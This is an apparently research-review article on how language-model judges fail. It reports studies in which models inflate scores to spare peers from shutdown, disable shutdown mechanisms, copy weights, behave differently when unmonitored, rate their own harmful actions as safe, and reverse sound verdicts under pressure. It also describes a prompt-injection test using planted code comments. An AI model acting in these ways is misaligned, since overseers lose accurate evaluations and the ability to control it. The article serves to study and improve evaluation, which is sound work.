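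How often Claude kept the charitable role also depended on the type of statement. In English, it did so in about half of the texts on economic claims and on contested evidence, but in only 18% of those on ideologically charged positions. All ten of the charged statements defend positions more common on the American right, so a political leaning in the model could explain the low figure just as well as the facts could.

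Mistral kept the role more often than Claude, and much of the difference is associated with Mistral's more generous scoring. Claude gave a Logos score of −1 in half of its texts, while Mistral did so in 32 of 144. If Claude had given Mistral's mix of scores and kept the role as often as before at each score, it would have kept the role in about 59% of texts, much closer to Mistral's 67%. Claude may be the more severe rater, or it may have better information about the evidence. Generous scoring is also part of the charitable role, so the comparison doesn't prove that Mistral's lead is an artefact. Mistral kept the role in 31% of the texts it scored at −1, which suggests that not all models abandon the role completely at that score.

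Mistral Large also classified its own texts in this comparison. Dietrich had chosen it as the classifier because it was not one of TRUST's usual judges, but that reason no longer applied once it played the charitable role. It may have recognised charity more readily in its own writing style. The study measures accuracy by treating the assigned role as the correct answer, so its figures cannot distinguish a classifier's mistake from a judge's departure from its role. Having people label a sample of the texts would help to separate the two.

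Other studies suggest that models can generally argue against their own views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded which side four models took on 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, then had them debate both sides. The models were less persuasive when they argued against their recorded view, yet another model rated those arguments higher in quality. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models told to oppose a message did so, and 76.0% of the replies leaned towards disagreement, compared with 25.7% in ordinary debates. Neither result rules out a special difficulty with refuted claims, since the questions in the first study had no factual answer. Facts probably weaken an assigned role, but Dietrich's figures cannot show by how much.

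### When leaving a role is a fault

A judge can read a false statement charitably without saying anything false. It can report that the evidence doesn't support the death penalty as a deterrent, give a low Logos score, and then explain the worry about violent crime behind the claim. The revised prompt asked for both an honest score and a search for something valid. Claude never did both at a Logos score of −1, which does look like a failure to do the job.

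The critic's role is harder when a statement is true. The critic can point to overconfident wording or missing context, but inventing objections makes the panel worse. A critic that finds no serious objection and says so gives the panel useful information. Gemini went further, since the classifier labeled as charitable all 54 texts that Gemini wrote about statements it had scored +1 or +2. A reader who believed a critic had tested those statements would have been misled, even if each text was accurate.

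Whether agreement among the judges is a problem also depends on the panel's purpose. If the grade is meant to measure factual quality, three judges who agree that a statement is false may all be right. If it is meant to represent a range of readings, the same agreement hides that one reading is missing. TRUST could let a judge declare that it cannot honestly fill its role, and could show users which stances went into the median.

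Different standpoints may not add much even when the judges keep them. In a panel of 32 judges with different personas, described in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026), differences between the judges' average scores explained at most 1.0% of the variation, while differences between tasks explained 24% to 29%. The rest came from how particular judges scored particular tasks. Some of that could be useful disagreement, but most of it was probably noise, because a single judge's scores were almost impossible to reproduce (a correlation of 0.003). The panel's average was still stable, but averaging out the noise could produce that stability without any contribution from the personas.

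### Agents that take over their partner's role

Judges in TRUST get at most a few rounds, but some agents have to hold a role through a long conversation. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents book hotel rooms, buy cars or order supplies from seller agents. Each agent had its own goals and private information. Sometimes the customer began to talk like the seller, which Shekkizhar and colleagues call echoing. In one example, a customer agent proposed a hotel package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted.

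The study ran over 2,500 conversations with 22 customer models or settings and three kinds of seller. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and looked for echoing, meaning a message that fitted the partner's role better than the speaker's own. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. GPT-4o itself echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations. Reasoning models echoed slightly less than others (32.8% against 37.7%), and more reasoning effort made no difference. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, so a success rate would not have revealed the problem.

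Echoing became more likely as conversations went on and started at turn 7.6 on average. Conversation length can't be the only cause, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 echoed least often, but when they did, it happened around turns 3 and 4.

Explicit instructions not to take the partner's side reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still had a rate of 64% to 73% across all the prompts. Requiring every reply to state the agent's role in a separate field before the message worked better, reducing the rate to 9%. That figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models had trouble with the format. The fix is therefore untested on the model that echoed most, and the results don't show a fall from 70% to 9%.

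Part of the problem may be how developers present the conversation to the model. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) gave each agent a version of the history that labelled its own messages "self" and the other agent's messages "partner". Human reviewers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the standard history, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. But Shekkizhar and colleagues already gave each agent its own version of the history, so labelling probably doesn't explain all of the echoing in their study.

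Most of these agents were negotiators, and none was grading work. Echoing was much rarer in a fourth setting, a medical consultation. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary grading, because a judge that reads one prompt and returns one verdict never reaches a seventh turn. They are more relevant to a judge that supervises a long task or interviews the model it assesses. An interviewing judge might also yield to a challenge. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that the helpful-assistant persona drifted during long programming sessions in models from ten organisations, and that a single reminder of the persona restored the original manner. Its comparison of models rests mainly on one session.

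### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents in a team can also keep to their roles so closely that nobody judges the final result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

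Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own or in one team is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another team.

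Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. The manager had split the work into eight parts, and agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program on real data. They also noticed harmful results less often and, when they did, were less likely to try to fix them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

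This analysis is correlational, and the model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, which limits the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Adding reviewers, which effectively act as judges, did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also prompted all three kinds of reviewer to consider the safety of the whole system. A reviewer could send back the part it was checking, but had no general power to repair the system.

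Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file. This raised the sepsis safety score by 26 points over the ordinary team, although the effect was uneven on two of the five models. Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable arrangement and raised the score by 32 points. In the recommender task, the lead alone helped inconsistently, and Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below the single agent even with the combination.

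## Judges that rate as author or as conversation partner

The reviewers in those teams were separate agents, but many developers ask the model that did the work, in the same conversation, whether the work is correct or safe. The model may then answer as the author instead of as a judge. A judge can also start acting as an agreeable conversation partner when somebody disputes its verdict. In both cases the verdict has the expected form, so a parser accepts it and it isn't counted as missing.

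### The same work in three positions

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model's rating of a piece of work depends on where the work appears in a conversation. In the fresh-context format, the user presents the work in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, the work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it within one reply. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate work more favourably when it appears in the model's own turn than when a user presents it in a fresh context.

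The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one coding test, the models wrote patches for reported bugs and rated them for correctness on a ten-point scale. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one working patch and one broken one, the fresh-context judge would put them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100, compared with about 11 times in 100 for the same-turn judge.

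Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which brought the two groups closer together and lowered AUROC. General leniency can't explain the drop, since it leaves AUROC unchanged. A developer therefore can't repair the ratings by raising the pass mark.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced the 0.99. One passage attributes it to a model rating its own patches in a fresh context. According to the caption of the matching plot, GPT-5 rated its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the other. A third passage names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge throughout. The team's LessWrong post about the study, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, compares 0.99 on fixed examples from elsewhere with 0.89 on the judge's own work, both in the same-turn format. If the caption is right, some of the drop may come from the change of judge.

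Other results in the study don't depend on that comparison. In a security test, Khullar and colleagues added code comments that looked like a maintainer's notes but contained unsafe instructions. This is a form of prompt injection, in which text inside the material gives the model instructions. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed and introduced a vulnerability, so any approval would be a mistake, and then asked whether each patch should be approved. In one setting, self-attribution made approval five times as likely.

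In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Reversals in the opposite direction, where a model rated its own action as riskier, were 5 to 10 times less common across the computer-use tests. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reported a milder effect. Models that the experimenters had forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

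Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of its code, and the bias did not consistently decline with more reasoning.

### Why fixed examples make the judge look better

Telling a judge who wrote the work has little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings stayed within about half a point of one another whether the prompt included "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" or no statement of authorship. Deleting "your" from a prompt therefore does little to change the ratings if the work still appears in the model's own turn.

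The bias seems to need both placement in the model's own earlier turn and work that the model really produced. When Khullar and colleagues put one model's patch into another model's earlier turn, the bias was usually much smaller or absent. Seven of the ten models were on average harsher on essays they had not written when the essays appeared as their own. Models may recognise their own work in some way, but the study did not establish how.

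This can mislead developers who test a judge on other models' work. Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to review its own patches at the end of each task. Running the agent on every test case is expensive, so the developer takes a fixed set of patches from other models, inserts each as the agent's previous reply and asks for a rating. The ratings separate good patches from bad almost perfectly, and the developer sets a pass mark. In use, the agent reviews patches it has just written, and it rates the bad ones higher than it rated the bad patches in the test. The test didn't reveal this because the agent hadn't written any of the patches in it.

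The bias can appear even with fixed examples, as it did in a set of computer-use scenarios in which none of the actions came from the judge. But a developer can't count on seeing it there, so it is safer to let the agent produce new work and rate it twice, once in its own turn and once in a fresh context.

The experiments were simple, and none followed an agent through a long task. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that nearly all the other models rated GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered how informative the ratings were. This is a fair reason to doubt the 0.99, but a weaker reason to doubt the shift between formats, which compares ratings of the same work.

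A judge may also favour its own work when it compares several answers, but this is harder to interpret because a strong model may really have written the best one. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical conversations with how outside judges rank the same conversations. All 32 estimates, covering lengths from two to eight turns, showed the judge ranking its own work higher than the outside judges did. One judge, Opus, also gave its own work lower scores than the outside judges did, which can happen when a judge scores its rivals even more harshly than itself.

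Khullar and colleagues saw little sign of models favouring their own code when judging it in a fresh context, according to a reply under *Self-Attribution Bias*. The two results may differ because code has tests and a fairly clear standard, while judging a medical conversation depends more on the judge's taste. A fresh context takes the judge out of the author's role but can't remove its preference for a certain style.

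### Stubborn about an answer, soft under criticism

The same model can both defend its own work and yield too easily to a critic. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both tendencies with questions such as the latitude of a city. The model chose between two answers, received advice from a supposed second model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. In half the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the letters "xx" replaced it.

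Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. All the changes with the answer visible came after opposing advice, which implies a rate of about 39% in that condition if opposing advice, supporting advice and no advice count equally.

Opposing advice should sometimes change a model's mind, and probability theory gives a standard for how much. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. The model's confidence in B should then fall to

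$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The model should keep B as its answer. If the adviser had chosen B, the model's confidence should have risen to about 0.90. Compared with this standard, the models gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. Kumaran and colleagues describe both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now old models.

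This may explain why the same judge could approve its own faulty code and later abandon a sound verdict on someone else's. Seeing its own answer makes the model stick to it, while criticism makes the model more likely to change it. Which effect is stronger depends on the details of the conversation rather than on the quality of the work, as it should.

### The same counterargument as a reply and side by side

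Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked why models give way so readily in conversation even though they seem competent at judging two competing answers. They collected multiple-choice questions that two models answered differently and exactly one answered correctly. Each model was right about half the time.

In the follow-up format, a user replied to the model's answer with the other model's full reasoning. In the side-by-side format, the model saw the question and both answers together and had to decide which was correct. The table shows how often the model chose the other answer, both over all questions and over those it had first answered correctly.

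| Model | All questions, follow-up | All questions, side by side | First answer correct, follow-up | First answer correct, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
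| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

Seven of the eight models gave in more often in the follow-up format. The differences for DeepSeek-V3 and for GPT-4.1 mini over all questions could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini clearly gave in more often in the side-by-side format, so that format isn't a safe default for every model.

The first answer lost more often in the follow-up format, even though it appeared in the model's own turn, which tended to protect it in the experiments on self-attribution and visible answers. But the side-by-side prompt asked the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before deciding, while the follow-up prompt asked for only the final letter. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra reasoning rather than the user's presence.

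The wording of a challenge also affected how often the models adopted an alternative answer. When a formal prompt asked them to assess the alternative, they adopted it 24.1% of the time on average. When a user flatly asserted that the answer should be something else, they adopted it 84.5% of the time, although neither message contained an argument. When the challenge gave a full chain of reasoning in formal language, they adopted the alternative 56.1% of the time.

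The models were somewhat sensitive to the quality of an argument. For a sample of 319 full rebuttals, another model scored both the original reasoning and the rebuttal out of 25. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher when the tested model had changed its answer, and the original reasoning scored 2.58 points higher when it had not.

Models also correct mistakes when they give way. Kim and Khashabi subtract the rate at which models gave up correct answers from the rate at which they gave up wrong ones. The difference is 24.6 points in the side-by-side format, 21.1 after a full rebuttal and 17.1 after a flat assertion. Since about half of the first answers were correct, accuracy would rise from 50% to roughly 62%, 61% and 59%, respectively, so the follow-up format does little harm on this measure.

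A judge that is usually right has much more to lose. Suppose its first verdict is correct 90% of the time and somebody always argues for the opposite. On average, the models gave up 45.2% of their correct answers and 66.4% of their wrong ones after a full rebuttal. At those rates, accuracy would fall to

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.452) + 0.1 \times 0.664 \approx 0.56$$

With the averages for side-by-side presentation (31.1% and 55.7%), accuracy would fall to about 68%, so constant opposing arguments would make a good judge less accurate even in that format. These rates may not carry over to a stronger judge, but the example shows why a reversal rate is hard to interpret unless we know how often the first verdict was right.

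### Two ways to challenge a verdict

When a student disputes a mark, Owen should change it if the student has found a paragraph that Owen overlooked, but keep it if the student is just insistent. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, studied the same situation with language model judges. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compare 100 pairs of answers, then challenged the verdicts by casting doubt on them, appealing to authority, or arguing for one of the answers.

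When their verdicts were not challenged, the judges were almost perfectly consistent. Repeating the original prompt changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. A developer who tested only repeatability would have concluded that these verdicts were stable.

In the stress test, each challenge was an argument for the answer the judge had rejected. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts, and 74% when the challenge appealed to authority. This design measures how easily opposition can overturn a verdict, but it can't show whether a challenger can lead the judge to any answer they choose, because every reversal moves the judge to the answer named in the challenge.

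In the balanced design, Dutta and Moharir chose the answer that the challenge would name without regard to the judge's first verdict, so the challenge supported that verdict about half the time. The judges reversed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the named answer 1.8 percentage points less often than after a neutral request, so they did not move towards it overall.

The balanced result is stranger than the average suggests. Let *a* be the reversal rate when the challenge opposed the first verdict, and *b* the rate when it supported the verdict. After a neutral request, 51.3% of verdicts already matched the named answer. If those verdicts were the same as the first ones, as the lack of neutral reversals suggests, then

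$$0.487a + 0.513b = 0.194$$

$$0.487a - 0.513b = -0.018$$

The first equation counts all reversals. The second counts reversals towards the named answer minus reversals away from it. Solving them gives *a* ≈ 0.18 and *b* ≈ 0.21, so the judges abandoned their verdicts about as often when the challenger agreed with them as when the challenger disagreed.

That doesn't look like deference to the challenger's opinion. The judge may have treated the challenge as a sign that something was wrong with its verdict and switched regardless of which answer the challenger preferred. Opposing challenges also succeeded 49% of the time in the stress test but only about 18% of the time in the balanced one. The two tests probably differed in something besides the direction of the challenge, so neither figure should serve as a general reversal rate.

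Appeals to authority also reduced agreement with human preferences more in the stress test, from 67% to 48%, than in the balanced test, from 63.7% to 60.5%. In the stress test, 64% of the reversals with a human label moved away from the human preference. In the balanced test, the other challenges didn't reduce agreement. A stress test is relevant when one party wants to overturn the verdict, such as a student appealing a low mark. The balanced test is closer to a discussion with a questioner who has no fixed side.

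The judges' stated confidence was not a useful warning that they would reverse a verdict. All their confidence ratings were between 70 and 100, including those for verdicts they later reversed. Disagreement between the two judges was a better predictor of reversals. In the stress test, the reversal rate was 75% for pairs on which the judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% for the others. After a reversal, the judges usually wrote a new justification that shared little with the old one, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the judge has found a real mistake.

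Over a series of challenges, the share of verdicts that differed from the judges' first ones rose and then fell. It was 10.2% after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after an appeal to authority, and 18.6% after an argument about the answers. The final verdict can therefore depend on when the conversation stops. Both judges belong to the GPT-4o family, and the experiment would be worth repeating with current models.

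### Checking only what the parties have shown

A judge that is independent of the author and never challenged can still judge from the author's point of view, by accepting the author's account of the problem and checking the answer against it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) call this frame inheritance in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They found it in a form of debate in which a strong model, the proposer, answers a question, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer.

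The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. When judges wrongly endorsed a puzzle answer, they had inherited the proposer's framing in 89% to 100% of the reviewed cases, accepting the proposer's rule and following its worked examples. The nearest equivalent on programming problems was to work through only the proposer's or critic's test cases, which judges did in 35% to 70% of wrong endorsements, depending on the models.

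One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of connected points, with a given number of points and a given total for the sizes of its branches. For *n* points, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. A judge without a critic traced the problem's sample cases and one trivial case, and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out independently and tried three points with a total of 3. The minimum for three points is 5, so the program was wrong not to reject that total.

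On the puzzles, hearing the proposer defend its answer also helped Claude Opus 4.5 recognise correct answers, but it made the model more likely to accept wrong ones. The model wrongly rejected correct answers in 2.5% of all cases, down from 21.0%, while wrong endorsements rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

Adding a critic helped three of the five judges. The table shows wrong endorsements as a share of all cases and the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

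| Judge and task | Wrong endorsements, proposer only | Wrong endorsements, with critic | Own checking, proposer only | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 18.3% | 8.3% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 27.7% | 18.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 16.0% | 8.7% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 13.5% | 13.5% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 13.3% | 14.9% | 67% | 53% |

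The last two judges checked less after a critic had commented. In one case, the critic correctly warned gpt-oss-20B that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table of checks that included a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and endorsed the program with a confidence of 0.99. If a prompt only asks for verification, a judge may write what looks like a check without actually checking the program.

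These two judges were also paired with critics that were no better than they were at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the comparison can't distinguish a judge's failure to check from a critic's failure to contribute something useful. With only five pairings, other differences between the models could matter too.

The rates of checking also deserve some caution, because Claude Opus labelled the judges' behaviour and no human has checked a sample of its labels. The questions it used depended on whether each verdict was right. It also gave another Opus model nearly perfect marks for checking. That judge may have deserved them, but there is evidence that models favour their own work. The wrong endorsements are firmer evidence, because hidden tests and known solutions determined which answers were correct.

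### Choosing a remedy

When a model has to judge work it has just produced, the obvious remedy is to have it do so in a fresh context, as Khullar and colleagues recommend. This takes a little more computation, because the developer can't reuse what is already stored for the conversation. The fresh context may also lack information the judge needs, such as the user's permission for an action that would otherwise look dangerous. The developer can copy the relevant facts into the new conversation without presenting the action as the judge's own.

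The evidence that a fresh context improves error-finding is weaker than the theory suggests. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The score was F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 28.6% |
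| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original instructions | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the original session, but its small lead over a single review in the original session could be due to chance. The first version of the paper claimed a broader advantage. Song withdrew that claim after excluding records that could not be verified and finding that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs.

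Planted errors may be a poor test of reviewing in a fresh session, since the model didn't make them. If self-attribution bias is strongest for output the model actually produced, the study could underestimate the benefit. Still, the fresh session found only 27% of the errors, so a new conversation isn't enough to make a weak reviewer a strong one.

Kim and Khashabi suggest evaluating disputed verdicts in a new session, where the judge would see the original verdict and the objection side by side, without the pressure to reply to a user. Dutta and Moharir propose that a judge should have to identify a substantive mistake before it changes a verdict, but they haven't tested this. The rule would need some outside check, because their judges readily produced new justifications after a reversal.

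Under either arrangement, a judge can still adopt the proposer's account of the problem, because a new session can include that account along with the work. The judge needs evidence that doesn't come from the proposer, such as a test it devised or a critic's counterexample it has verified. For code, a program can run the test, so the result doesn't depend on the judge's description of what the code would do.

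A single critique may be enough. In the three pairings where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers first test, on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, whether the critic is better than the judge working alone. They should also check whether the judge verifies what the critic says, since gpt-oss-20B approved a program even after being shown a correct counterexample.

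## Judges that respond to consequences and to whom they rate

A fresh context takes a judge out of the author's position, but the new prompt can still contain facts that should not affect the score, such as the consequences of a low score or which model did the work. Suppose Owen hears that one student will lose a scholarship with any mark below 3. He may find a reason to give a 3 to an essay that deserves a 2, and mark the rest of the pile as before. His average would barely change, whereas severity as a stable trait would affect all his marks.

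### When a low score has consequences

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when a low score would harm the model they rate. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. Each prompt had a good answer, a subtly harmful or misleading one, a refusal and an openly harmful one. Three open-weight judges labelled every response safe or unsafe.

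At baseline, the judge's standing instructions consisted of one line telling it to be a helpful assistant. The other three conditions added two sentences of context. The judge read that models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining, that they would face permanent shutdown, or that models with consistently high scores would go out to millions of users. With four conditions and three judges, this makes 18,240 judgements. The measure is the verdict shift, in percentage points:

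$$\Delta V = 100 \times (u_{\text{context}} - u_{\text{baseline}})$$

Here *u* is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe, so a negative shift means leniency.

Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency. The largest shift they highlight is 9.8 points, for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a judge that reasons before answering. It labelled 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe at baseline, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment.

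The averages are supposed to cover both safety benchmarks, but they don't match the paper's own complete results, which give smaller shifts:

| Judge | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, as reported | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, from the complete results | −1.3 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, as reported | −3.1 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, from the complete results | −2.6 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
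| DeepSeek-V3, as reported | −3.3 | −2.6 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, from the complete results | −2.6 | −1.1 | −2.4 |

All nine averages are still negative, so the judges did lean towards leniency, but unevenly. Across the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, response type and consequence, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The promise of deployment made DeepSeek-R1 more lenient on HarmBench and stricter on all four types of response from WildGuard, so its average shift was close to zero.

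The averages also exclude MT-Bench, where the shifts were larger and went in both directions. When DeepSeek-V3 was told that high scores would lead to deployment, the share of flawed answers it labelled unsafe fell by 12.5 percentage points. When it was told that low scores would lead to shutdown, the share of refusals it labelled unsafe rose by 11.3 points. It had already labelled 55% of these refusals unsafe at baseline, which suggests that it was marking them down for being unhelpful.

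Gupta and colleagues had expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, since a mistake would reach millions of people. They suggest that training has given the judges a habit of avoiding conflict whenever the stakes seem high. The baseline prompt contained no context, so a simpler possibility is that any two sentences about the purpose of the evaluation would have made the judges a little more lenient. A condition with neutral context, such as a statement that the scores are for an archive, would have tested this.

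Gupta and colleagues claim that the judges never mention the stakes in their reasoning. They searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for a list of words in all 4,560 judgements with a stated consequence, found no matches, and concluded that nobody could detect the bias by reading the reasoning. But the list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". A model that reasons about thousands of responses, many of them harmful, would almost certainly use one of these words by chance, so the count of zero seems more likely to come from a fault in the search than from a real absence of these words. The complete results also account for only about 3,460 of the 4,560 judgements.

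For a developer, the borderline cases matter most. DeepSeek-R1 rated subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe 23.7 points more often than good ones, but only 15.2 points more often when deployment was at stake, so its verdicts were less informative. Some of the leniency was an improvement. For example, Qwen's false alarms on good HarmBench answers fell from 10.0% to 7.3%. An average shift of one or two points is also small compared with the judges' ordinary errors, since Qwen passed 61% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses even when no consequence was mentioned.

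### Raising a colleague's score

The judges in that experiment knew nothing about the model they were rating. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a history of working with the other model. Kahn (2026) explains in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the scenarios took place at a fictional company called OpenBrain, where an honest assessment would lead to the other model's shutdown. In one task, the judge scored 20 of the other model's answers against a benchmark. A score below a threshold meant shutdown, and the answers were bad enough to fall below it. In another task, the judge graded a year of financial results from A to C. The results showed steady losses that called for a C, which also meant shutdown.

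No prompt told the judge to protect anyone. The judge learned about its peer from company records or a stored memory, which gave the pair a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. These three histories served as a control for the relationship. When measuring score inflation, the researchers also subtracted a baseline, which should remove any leniency the model would have shown anyway.

All eight models protected their peers in some way, and they did so more for cooperative peers than for uncooperative ones. The most often quoted rates are for behaviors other than inflating scores. Gemini 3 Flash's 99.7% is the share of runs in which it disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer, and Gemini 3 Pro's 97% is its rate of copying a peer's weights (the numbers that make up a model) to another server.

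The models described inflating scores in their private notes. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner, and Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to mark wrong answers as correct so that the total would pass the threshold. Some models scored accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and inflated the scores when they did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown "unethical". For oversight, a refusal is much better than an inflated score, because overseers can see that a score is missing and are not misled by a false one.

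Other researchers later repeated the experiments with five of the eight models, and a good working history again increased protection in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup, so Google may have changed something behind the service. The replication therefore supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

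The same researchers also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, keeping the working history the same. Across four models, the judges protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. The researchers checked the judges' reports and confirmed that the judges had understood which of the two they were rating. This is the most informative result on the subject, because if the judges had been acting out of loyalty to other AIs, they should have protected the human much less. A strong preference for AI peers would probably have shown up, but the experiment can't rule out a small one, because with 50 runs per condition, the margin of error on a difference between two rates near 50% is about 20 percentage points either way.

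### What names and labels change

In the second round of TRUST, the panel that grades political statements, the judges originally saw the names of one another's models along with the scores. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, worried that this could lead to the kind of protection Potter and colleagues had found, and proposed removing the names. The later experiment on peer identity tested whether judges move towards their peers more when they can see the names. For each judge and each scoring dimension,

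$$\text{signal} = (s_2 - s_1) \times \text{sign}(\bar{p} - s_1)$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the judge's scores in the two rounds, and *p̄* is the average first-round score of the other two judges. The sign is +1 if that average is above the judge's own first-round score and −1 if it is below. In one run, GPT-5.2 gave a statement about the minimum wage a 0 for Logos, while the other two judges gave −1 and 0. GPT-5.2 then lowered its score to −1. Multiplying the change of −1 by the sign of −1 gives a signal of +1, which means the judge moved towards the others.

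Dietrich averaged these signals for four panels, first with the names visible and then with them removed everywhere. The last column of the table compares two runs with visible names, which should have given the same result.

| Panel | Names visible | Names removed | Difference | Gap between identical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 0.239 | 0.208 | +0.030 | 0.019 |
| Three Gemini judges | 0.469 | 0.432 | +0.037 | 0.062 |
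| Three GPT judges | 0.653 | 0.566 | +0.087 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 | −0.031 | 0.037 |

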